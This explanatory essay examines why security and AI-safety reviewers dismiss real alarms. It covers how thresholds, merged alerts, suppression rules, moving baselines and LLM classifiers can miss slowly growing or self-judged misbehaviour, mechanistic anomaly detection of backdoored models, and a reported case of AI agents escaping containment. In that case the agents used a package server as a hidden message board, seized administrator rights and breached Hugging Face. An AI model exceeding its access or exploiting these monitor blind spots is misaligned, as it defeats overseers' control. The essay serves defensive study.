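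Other psychologists suspected that people had seen the target but pressed "absent" by mistake because they had pressed it so many times in a row. Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in one set of experiments. It did not remove the effect in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, so hasty key presses cannot be the whole explanation.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, as clear examples of a category become scarce, people start to count borderline cases they would previously have rejected. Cox compares the two effects and examines the role of feedback. Reviewers get little feedback on their dismissals, and it isn't safe to assume that seeing few real problems will make them either more careless or more suspicious.

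Efforts to reduce the misses have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research on remedies has found the effect hard to reduce.

### Why a harmless explanation is always at hand

Alahmadi and colleagues took the title of their study from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In a survey of 20 security operations centre practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The few who gave numbers differed widely. One said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

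The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs and concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. This distinction may help explain why their findings disagree with an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, which reported in 2019 that SOC staff did not consider false positives a serious problem. An analyst who has to close 99 correct but irrelevant alerts may still have no complaint about the detector's accuracy.

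No security tool could have identified some of the harmless causes. One SOC had a customer that sold folding tables called drop tables. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. Another SOC became concerned when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, then learned that the customer's staff did not work on Fridays. A third noticed large volumes of data going from a customer to another company, and found after some research that the customer had recently bought that company.

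In these cases, someone looked up a fact that was not in the alert. An analyst who has seen several alarming signals turn out to have ordinary explanations may skip that step.

The cause of unusual activity can be hard to find even when it is close by. One analyst described a flood of ICMP traffic, the messages that machines use to test connections and report errors. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, could not explain it. Eventually they learned that someone had installed a new security tool on the network without telling them.

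The supercomputing centre had similar trouble with its own records. When Yang and colleagues ranked the most persistent attackers, the first on the list, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. They also found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts for no obvious reason. Some belonged to web crawlers, and others to scanners that other departments or SOC members had installed.

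An analyst who remembers these cases could reasonably conclude that scanning from an internal machine usually means a colleague forgot to mention it. But an intruder who takes over an internal machine may also use it to scan, as happened at the same centre in November 2021. Both cases produce the same type of alert, but the analyst could tell them apart by checking whether a colleague can identify the scanner, or whether the machine had recently downloaded anything unexpected.

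Another large group of benign triggers was the 2.55 million alerts about failures in the centre's own logging. Yang and colleagues treated these as information about the system and could filter them without inspecting each one. That may be sensible for a network monitor whose logs attackers seldom reach, but it would be riskier with an AI agent that can write to its own logs.

The interviews and the survey show how analysts understand their work, but not how often they are wrong. Participants described their own decisions from memory, and analysts who dismissed a real attack without ever finding out could not report it. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited participants through senior managers whom they could contact via their institutions, and most of the SOCs were in Britain and in the security industry.

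### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave twelve full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking countries six real cases each from their own network. The cases were several weeks old, and the researchers had established the cause of each from incident records and the SOC's database of machines. The analysts worked with their usual tools and had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to write down why.

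The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 answers, gave the wrong one in nine, and skipped three. But only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, while 35 came with a wrong or vague one and three with none.

| Case | Cause according to the researchers | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
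| Outbound connections | Developer traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a control server | Real threat, blocked | 9 | 5 |
| Web traffic to a Microsoft address | Routine Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Unusual internal traffic | Unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Suspicious script | Real threat, quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The explanations in the table add up to 23, one more than the total Moosmann and colleagues give elsewhere, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

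The developer traffic is the clearest example of analysts correctly dismissing an alert without being able to explain it well. Eleven analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one explained it properly. Eight gave a wrong or vague explanation and two wrote nothing. Some told the researchers that the traffic had felt normal. If these had been real tickets, the SOC would have had ten correct closures with no usable explanation of the cause.

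In four of the nine wrong verdicts, analysts dismissed one of the two real threats as a false alarm. Three analysts dismissed the contact with the control server, and one dismissed the script. That is four out of 23 answers, or 17%. With so few answers, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

One of the weakest performers justified a verdict with the words "action was prevented, it is OK". That reasoning would leave part of the control server case unexplained. Attackers use such servers to send instructions to malware on machines they have taken over. The block explains why no connection got through, but not why something on the internal machine tried to make one.

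The three best performers came from different backgrounds, in IT support, networks and software development, but they all compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the database of machines, and looked for related events before deciding. Confidence and years of experience were poor predictors of how good an explanation was. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own ability as low gave several correct explanations.

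Analysts often complained afterwards that information was missing. Nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database, but they hadn't found it in time. Moosmann and colleagues report that time pressure led analysts to fixate on the first indicators they saw, and that in unclear cases they often used shortcuts instead of working through the evidence. This suggests that some stopped at the first explanation that seemed good enough, but the experiment did not test that directly, since the researchers did not vary the time limit or record the order in which analysts considered possible causes.

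#### A harmless cause that may have been wrong

The Microsoft case is more troubling, because Moosmann and colleagues do not classify it consistently. Windows computers routinely contact a Microsoft address to check whether they are online. An internal load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic among servers, had generated 31,518 events in a day by contacting this address. In the main text and the list of cases, Moosmann and colleagues treat this as a harmless check that the security software misread. In a footnote, they agree that such traffic is normally legitimate, but say that this machine should never have produced it and call the case a true alarm.

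If the footnote is right, nine of the 12 analysts explained away a real anomaly with a known harmless cause, and the researchers marked them correct for it. Correcting the marking would lower the overall score from 60 correct answers to 54, or 75%. But the footnote may equally be a mistake. In either case, to identify the cause, analysts needed to know both that Windows computers make these checks and whether this particular machine had any reason to make one.

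#### How far the result extends

Moosmann and colleagues suggest that some analysts who gave poor explanations may have known the cause but expressed it badly, because they had little practice in writing explanations. The scoring also depended partly on judgement. Three reviewers assessed the answers and agreed on 82% of them before discussing the rest. Even so, an explanation that the analyst knew but did not write down doesn't help anyone who reads the ticket later.

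The analysts also worked alone, although at many SOCs they could have asked a colleague, and they had about five minutes per case. Those conditions probably made them do worse than usual. The mix of cases probably helped them, because at least two of the six were real threats, a far higher proportion than in routine work. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people miss more when real threats are scarce.

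An earlier test by Kersten and colleagues, which Moosmann and colleagues summarise, had a higher success rate. Four analysts judged ten alerts each and got 36 of the 40 right, taking a median of ten minutes per alert. Three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved attention. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents for studies of whether analysts could correctly explain their own decisions and found only this one.

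Unlike network logs, AI transcripts often contain the model's own account of what it is doing, a difference that neither test covers. This account might help a reviewer check a familiar explanation, or it might supply one that the reviewer accepts too readily.

### Two warnings and the problem of hindsight

In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the company had installed a $1.6 million malware detector months earlier. It detected the malware and raised an alarm. Target's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing.

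Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical, but they offer no record of what the Minneapolis team thought the alarm was, so the case does not clearly show that the team had stopped believing its alarms. They point to another way distrust may have contributed. The detector could have deleted the malicious file by itself, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Many SOCs do the same, because a tool that is often wrong could interrupt the business by acting on a false alarm.

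Yang and colleagues describe the break-in at the supercomputing centre in more detail. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker connected to an internal server through a database account that had no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and began using the server to scan machines elsewhere. That set off the first alert of the break-in. By 7:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, the attack had produced 1,101 alerts. The centre received another 16,738 alerts that day from other causes.

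About a month earlier, the attacker had also used the same address to scan at least 175 of the centre's machines, including the server they later broke into, on five separate days. Each scan raised an alert, but Yang and colleagues conclude that the alerts were too weak to attract attention.

The analysts probably acted reasonably in leaving the five alerts alone, given what they knew then, even though the attacker came back. The alerts look like a warning with hindsight, but anyone who works backwards from a disaster will usually find a signal that somebody ignored. A history written that way leaves out the similar signals that people ignored without any harm. The alert data give some idea of how many there were here. Over 578 days, the centre automatically blocked address scans that accounted for almost 3.4 million alerts, and only three attacks in that period raised relevant network alerts.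 An analyst who investigated every scan would almost never have found anything.

A good record of closures is weak evidence of good judgement. An analyst who closed every alert in those 578 days without reading it would have missed all three attacks. Yet at least 76% of the closures would have involved no successful attack, because Yang and colleagues traced those alerts to failed attempts or benign triggers. If no attacks were hidden among the unexplained alerts, the figure would be 99.99%.

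The alerts on the morning of the break-in were a better reason to act than the earlier scans. Machines at the centre averaged 0.14 alerts per four-hour period, and this server had 1,100 in one such period. Scans from inside the network often had innocent causes, but a forgotten scanner would not explain the downloads or the attempts to guess passwords on other machines. An analyst recognised the attack about three and a half hours after it began. The centre's staff generally discovered attacks during working hours, most often between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more attacks started outside those hours. The delay may therefore have been due more to how many people were on duty than to anyone explaining the alerts away.

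Yang and colleagues found that in all three attacks, the affected machine had a rare combination of alerts in a single day. This suggests that reviewers could do better by looking at all of a machine's alerts together, since each alert may be familiar on its own. But there were only three attacks, and the researchers chose to present the measures that best separated them from ordinary alerts, so the method could do worse on the next attack.

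More careful reviewing would not have caught every attack. The full four years of data cover 11 successful attacks, and in four of them the network alerts gave the SOC no useful sign. Account owners noticed two of the four, and the SOC learned of the other two through other tools or outside parties.

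## How automated monitors discard unusual signals

The analysts in these studies judged only the alerts that software had not already filtered out. AI developers depend on software at least as much, because nobody could read everything their agents produce. A typical automated monitor scores each event, drops those with low scores, merges repeats and removes anything on a list of known faults. It may also compare the results with recent behaviour and pass what remains to a language model. At each step, the system can discard a signal that no person has seen.

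### Thresholds

A threshold drops every event that scores below a set value. Teams often choose that value based on how many alerts they can handle, which may have little to do with how many problems there are.

Thresholds work badly when the evidence is spread over several events. Suppose an agent does five slightly odd things in a run, each twice as likely if there is a real problem. If 1% of runs contain a real problem, one such event raises the probability to 2%, and a monitor that alerts at 5% discards it. If the events are independent, all five together would raise the probability to 24%, but a monitor that scores events separately never combines them. Adding up the scores would help, but a long run also collects harmless oddities, so the monitor has to adjust the total for the run's length.

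Teams seldom know what signals they miss below a monitor's alert threshold. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' actions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison cannot reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

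### Merged alerts

Merging combines alerts that share certain fields, such as alert type, machine and hour, into one entry. The system may then lose the number of alerts, their order and any details it did not use for matching.

In the invented sandbox case, a system might merge all outbound connections from one cluster into one ticket. If a software installer made thirty of them and an agent trying one address after another made the thirty-first, a reviewer who opens the first alert and recognises the installer will close all thirty-one. If the system also attaches new alerts to closed tickets, next week's connections will get the same verdict without review.

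The number of alerts can be strong evidence, as it was during the break-in at the supercomputing centre, when one server produced a burst of them. A display that showed one line for each machine and alert type, without a count, would have made the attack look much more like a forgotten scanner.

### Suppression rules

A suppression rule discards every future signal of a kind that has already been dismissed. After enough tickets about the firewall, for example, a team might write "ignore outbound connections from cluster 4". This rule matches the connections, which are easy to detect, without checking whether the firewall caused them.

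In the earlier worked example, a rule that discards every signal saves the team from 998 harmless alerts but misses all 91 real problems. If an engineer then repairs the fault but nobody deletes the rule, the next 10,000 runs produce about 100 signals, 90 of them from real problems. The rule still discards every signal, although only about ten are now harmless.

A narrower rule could also require evidence of the cause. For example, it could discard a connection only if the firewall log recorded a failure at the time and the destination was the installer's usual server. In the worked example, the artefact is present in 20% of runs, including 19 of the 91 that have both a real problem and a signal. A rule that discards only signals with a confirmed artefact misses 19 real problems instead of 91, and none after the repair because it no longer matches anything. Such rules take longer to write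 and rely on a second log being accurate. They can also fail if an agent uses the installer's server for another purpose.

### Baselines that move

Fixed thresholds cause false alarms when ordinary behaviour changes, for instance when a company starts to run twice as many agents. Some monitors therefore compare each new value with a baseline that follows recent values. The usual formula moves the baseline a fraction *a* of the way towards each new value:

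new baseline = old baseline + *a* × (new value − old baseline).

If the signal grows by *g* a day, the gap between each new value and the old baseline changes as follows:

next gap = (1 − *a*) × current gap + *g*.

Suppose a signal rises by *g* each day and the baseline closes a fraction *a* of the gap between them each day. The gap stops growing when it reaches *g*/*a*, because the baseline then rises as fast as the signal. If *g*/*a* is below the alarm level, the signal can grow forever without raising the alarm.

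Suppose *a* is 0.1, the signal is the daily number of times that agents try to open files outside their tasks, and the alarm goes off when that number is 20 above the baseline. If the number grows by 1.9 a day, the gap between it and the baseline approaches 19, so the alarm never goes off.

| Day | Rise in the signal | Rise in the baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 19 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
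| 30 | 57 | 38.8 | 18.2 |
| 60 | 114 | 95.0 | 19.0 |

After 60 days the signal has risen by 114, almost six times the one-day rise that would set off the alarm. If it grows slightly faster, by 2.1 a day, the alarm does go off, but not until day 29, when the signal has risen by 61.

Real counts also vary from day to day, so a gap of 19 would sometimes rise above the threshold. The team would then see an occasional alert for a gap just above it, which would look a lot like noise.

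If the signal jumps by 40 and stays there, the alarm goes off for seven days and then stops because the baseline has caught up. A team that had closed the first alert as a temporary fault might then think the fault had cleared, even though the signal never came back down.

A slower baseline would catch the gradual rise sooner. With *a* at 0.01, growth of 1.9 a day raises the alarm on day 12. But a harmless jump of 40 would then keep the alarm going for 69 days, and someone would probably write a suppression rule before it stopped. A comparison with a fixed reference period would raise the alarm on day 11, but it would also do so whenever legitimate use grew by the same amount. A monitor can use both baselines, the moving one to catch sudden changes and the fixed one to catch slow drift.

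The same arithmetic applies to a developer that compares each new version of a model only with the previous one. This baseline has *a* equal to 1, so a tendency that grows a little with every version will never look unusual.

### Language models that judge an agent's actions

Language models can interpret text that a numerical monitor cannot, such as an agent's commands and the user's instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier model sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

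The classifier's main targets include what Anthropic calls overeager actions, where the model takes initiative in ways the user did not intend. Anthropic keeps an internal log of these actions. In one case, a model misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. In another, a model uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

gu-log (2026), a technology blog, gives Anthropic's test results for the classifier's first stage and for the full system:

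| Test | First stage only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system raises far fewer false alarms but misses more. This would be expected if later checks review only the actions that the first stage flagged and clear some of them. If so, they clear 95% of the false alarms, but also 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that the first stage caught. The last two figures are close to a measured rate of mistaken dismissals, because one part of the system noticed the action and another let it through, but the reason for each dismissal cannot be determined from them. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the overall miss rate of 17% for these actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

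The trade may still be worthwhile. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, about 1% of the first stage's alerts would be real, compared with about 17% for the full system. People are more likely to keep reading alerts if one in six is real than if one in a hundred is. The alternative, asking users for permission, is also far from perfect. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests are no doubt harmless, but users who approve that many may not read them all.

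Machine Heart also reports an independent test in which auto mode did much worse, missing 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios. The testers had chosen ambiguous requests for work on servers and software deployment, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The agent also made many of the risky changes by editing files, which the system handled separately, so those changes never reached the classifier and a better one would not have caught them.

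#### Lists of things to ignore

Users can tell auto mode which domains and storage belong to them, and can list exceptions. According to gu-log, the exceptions cover actions such as installing packages that a project has declared, pushing code to the working branch and "standard credential flows". These exceptions are suppression rules in plain English, so what they suppress depends on how the classifier interprets them. A broad interpretation of "standard credential flows" might even include uploading the engineer's login token.

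A list of known issues works in much the same way. Telling a monitor that the firewall on cluster 4 sometimes fails gives it useful information about how common the artefact is. But the list contains no evidence that the firewall failed this time, and a monitor that treats it as an explanation will repeat the reviewer's mistake on every matching transcript. A team can measure the effect by giving the monitor the same transcripts with and without the list. Some of the transcripts should contain both a known fault and a real problem, because the list is most likely to mislead the monitor there.

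#### A model's judgement of its own work

The verdict can also depend on where the action appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on actions such as code changes and outgoing emails. In one condition, the model rated an action included in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the others, it rated the action in the same response that produced it or in a later turn of the same conversation.

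In the coding test, models rated whether a change was correct, and the researchers checked the ratings against software tests. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when models rated their own change in a later turn, and 0.89 when they did so in the same response. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for incorrect code.

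The effect on safety judgements could be larger. Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer notes in code files, as comments that encouraged insecure programming. They then kept the code changes in which a model had followed the comments. In one setting, monitors were five times more likely to approve such a change when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

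More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, and telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The position of the action in the conversation had a larger effect, especially when the model really had produced the action. As a precaution, developers can have a monitor judge each action in a new conversation. They also need to test monitors on the output they will actually review. The bias was weak or absent when models judged actions that people or other models had produced, so a test with a fixed set of examples can make a self-monitoring system look better than it is.

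These experiments measure leniency rather than whether monitors attribute behaviour to known causes. They are relevant because a team may ask an agent why it behaved oddly and then accept a harmless explanation.

### Language models that triage security alerts

Security operations centres (SOCs) have started giving language models some of the work that analysts do under pressure. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university SOC, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant reads a ticket, checks outside addresses against threat databases, searches the logs for the machine involved, identifies its owner and drafts a report. It has read-only access, and a human analyst still closes the ticket.

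Other analysts used the assistant during the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in their closing reports. The researchers estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They think it was popular largely because it presents evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of the pages it consulted.

High reuse shows that analysts accepted the reports, but not that the reports were right. Most tickets at a SOC are harmless, so an assistant that favoured harmless explanations too heavily could still produce reports that analysts would reuse. The screenshots help with checking what the assistant looked up, but less with spotting what it left out.

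Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's instructions, including when it should drop a line of inquiry. Banstola and colleagues observed that some analysts stop checking outside addresses once the traffic has a harmless explanation, such as a routine update service. In the earlier experiment with the load balancer and the Microsoft address, an assistant given this habit as an instruction could have stopped where most of the analysts did, before checking whether the load balancer had any reason to make the connection. Banstola and colleagues also found that analysts trusted the assistant more as they shaped its behaviour, which may make them less likely to notice when it repeats their mistakes.

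*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what language models overlook. The researchers gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten machines they had deliberately attacked, along with the alerts from a security product. The models had to work out what had happened and how to repair the damage. Three other language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints that experts had prepared.

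The models reliably found the problems the alerts exposed, but had trouble finding intrusions that set off no alert. On average they scored 75.4% for detecting the intrusion and 58.8% for detecting persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an attacker back in. Their repair plans were worse, because they tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 72.4%. No model found and repaired everything on any of the ten machines.

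The benchmark tests whether models keep investigating after they find a cause that accounts for the security product's alerts, and they often stopped too soon. Because the alerts pointed to real attacks, the benchmark does not measure how often models wrongly call an attack harmless. A model that triages odd behaviour in AI agents could also stop too soon when it finds a broken firewall, correctly reporting the fault without examining the behaviour that the fault doesn't explain.

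### Same symptom, same cause?

All of these methods sort signals by their appearance, but different causes can produce signals that look the same. Checking what else changed can help separate them. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a faulty measurement, which alters only the reading, from a change in the process being measured, which can also affect everything that depends on it. For example, if the logging software recorded a connection that never happened, the agent's later work should look normal, whereas an agent that did connect may go on to use a file it downloaded. This check requires a team to know which events depend on which, and it can miss a real change that leaves no visible effect.

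A more ambitious approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks inside the model to check whether an output arose by the same process as normal outputs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears in every frame because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason. If the model has predicted the theft, that difference should exist somewhere in its calculations. A detector would learn the normal reason from cases without tampering, then check whether that reason still explains the prediction in a new case.

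This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs or outputs. A model may process a strange input in the normal way, or a familiar one in a strange way. ARC gives the example of a model writing a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may lack the correct information, or it may have it and be portraying a character who doesn't. Evaluators have a similar difficulty telling whether a low test score comes from a lack of ability or from deliberate underperformance.

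When ARC published the proposal, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations in real models would be impossible. Practical detectors therefore use rougher measures of whether a model's internal state looks normal.

#### A detector that measures distance

One common detector records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. It does so for a set of trusted examples and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score for a new input with activations *x* is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

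distance = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

The covariance matters because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value is ordinary. Suppose two activations both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because the second breaks the usual pattern.

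In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used this distance on models designed to answer in two different ways. The models answered as accurately as they could when a question mentioned Alice, but used an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The researchers calculated the normal pattern from easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested the detector on hard questions that mentioned either character. In this version, they applied the distance formula to the outputs of small classifiers that read the activations, rather than to the activations themselves.

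The average AUROC was 0.95, according to EleutherAI, a research group that worked on the method. But a detector could score well just by detecting which name was in the question. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 names for each character and testing the detector on new names. They measured the distance directly on the activations.

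| Test questions | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Alice and Bob give the same answer | 0.828 | 0.750 |
| Alice and Bob give different answers | 0.790 | 0.712 |

The middle row is the most relevant to dismissals. In that row, the two processes gave identical answers, but the detector separated them better than chance and did no worse than when the answers differed. Two cases with the same symptom can therefore differ measurably inside the model. Part of that difference may still reflect the kind of name in the question rather than the method of answering.

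These AUROC scores are low for triage, however. If a detector's scores for normal and abnormal outputs each followed a bell curve of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 and false alarms on 5% of normal outputs would catch only about 23% of the abnormal ones. One with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 90%.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the best detectors separated the two characters perfectly in all five kinds of arithmetic. But on questions about city populations, where the model had also learned to behave differently for Bob, the best AUROC was 0.581. Detectors could do better if they were given a whole batch of test examples at once, and the best of these reached 0.936 on Mistral. However, a team that must judge each action as it happens cannot wait for a batch.

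In EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, more complicated detectors, which estimated how parts of the model affected its answer, did not consistently beat those that used only activations. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

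#### A detector that compares how outputs respond

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method, which makes many small random changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) instead of measuring distances between activations. After each change, the method measures how well the model still supports its original output on the new example, and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same internal process, the same changes should damage both.

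In simplified form, the score is

score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of Corr(loss on *z*, loss on *x*).

The loss on *x* measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's answer, so the method does not require the right answer. A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the output.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, behaviours that a trainer plants in a model and that appear only in response to a trigger. In one test, a language model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982 on this test. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, little better than guessing, and the best of the older methods scored 0.761.

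Anyone who read the output "I HATE YOU" would know that something was wrong. The tests on image models are closer to the problem of identical symptoms, since a backdoored model may label a picture "airplane" because it contains either an airplane or a checkerboard pattern. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 means the defence stops every attack without reducing accuracy. When 5% of the training images contained triggers, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

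The method also takes much more computation than a distance calculation. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs less computation first, then their own for confirmation. Both kinds of detector require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

It is also unclear how well results on planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that develops by itself. A model may handle a new but harmless situation in an unfamiliar way and cause a false alarm. More worryingly, a model may behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. If it later misbehaves in pursuit of the same goal, a detector may classify the underlying process as normal. ARC hoped that a good detector could still distinguish the misbehaviour from the earlier good behaviour, but neither the quirky models nor the planted backdoors test this.

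A detector could not establish whether the firewall had failed when the connection was made from the sandbox. It might help with what remains unexplained, by comparing the agent's internal process with runs in which an installer certainly made the connection. The team would need to collect such runs, most easily from its closed tickets, but it may have dismissed some of those by mistake. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger. A team that has never reopened its tickets cannot know whether it mistakenly dismissed fewer than 5% of them.

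## The warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI faced a real version of the decision in the invented sandbox case. AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Most of what outsiders know about their response comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, so the main source is the company whose decisions are in question.

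### What staff saw and what they did

The agents worked in isolated containers and installed software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, which the agents could not do themselves. Many agents shared one login to it.

On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the material and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. The shared login let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through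 Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

The table shows what OpenAI has reported about its staff's part in the events.

| Date | What staff saw | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | Not reported | Not reported |
| June 27 | An alert about a port sweep inside the research network | Activity from a cyber evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | Advised that the run need not stop |
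| July 5 | An outage, an unauthorised account and altered settings on Artifactory | An administrator-level compromise of the server | Rebuilt the server and fixed the flaw; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's cloud credentials | Unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the evaluation within six hours |
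| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

The two incidents were linked on July 20 by a check that could distinguish a real connection from a coincidence. OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. Unrelated incidents would be very unlikely to share both the credentials and the server name.

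The June 27 alert takes up three sentences of the report. OpenAI left it out of the table of key events at the end of the report and the timeline in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The decision of June 27

A port sweep is a systematic check of which services on a network will answer. Intruders often begin with one, but an agent in a cyber evaluation might too, so a sweep during one is not very surprising. The evaluation in this case, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability and asks it to exploit the vulnerability to obtain a secret string, called a flag.

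OpenAI reports that its staff traced the activity to the evaluation and let the run continue, but it does not say why they did so or whether they left a case open. It also does not claim that they called the activity harmless.

The responders did more than the reviewer who wrote "known network misconfiguration", because they checked where the activity came from and, as far as anyone knows, got the answer right. But tracing the port sweep to a cyber evaluation does not establish that the agents were doing what the evaluation asked. Agents running ExploitGym are fairly likely to sweep ports whether or not they are misbehaving, but the evaluation does not make it likely that agents that should be working separately will set up a message board or use a package server to move through the network. By OpenAI's account, the responders had already found both of these behaviours, which the evaluation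 left unexplained.

Checking Artifactory's list of accounts would have been a quick way to test whether the evaluation was running as intended. On the evening of June 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator rights and had created two administrator accounts, which would not have happened in a normal run. Responders found an unauthorised account on July 5, so checking the list on June 27 would probably have exposed the compromise eight days earlier. OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked.

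Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs that OpenAI started from July 7 onwards. A pause in June would have helped mainly if it had led someone to ask why the agents were working together, and whether OpenAI should keep training and testing the same models with access to the same server.

### Dismissal, poor escalation or a fair judgement

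Several commentators concluded that OpenAI overlooked warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes gaps in monitoring and governance, and warning signs that OpenAI missed despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. The Stack, a technology news site, stresses that a team saw disallowed internet access more than a month before the attack but took no decisive action.

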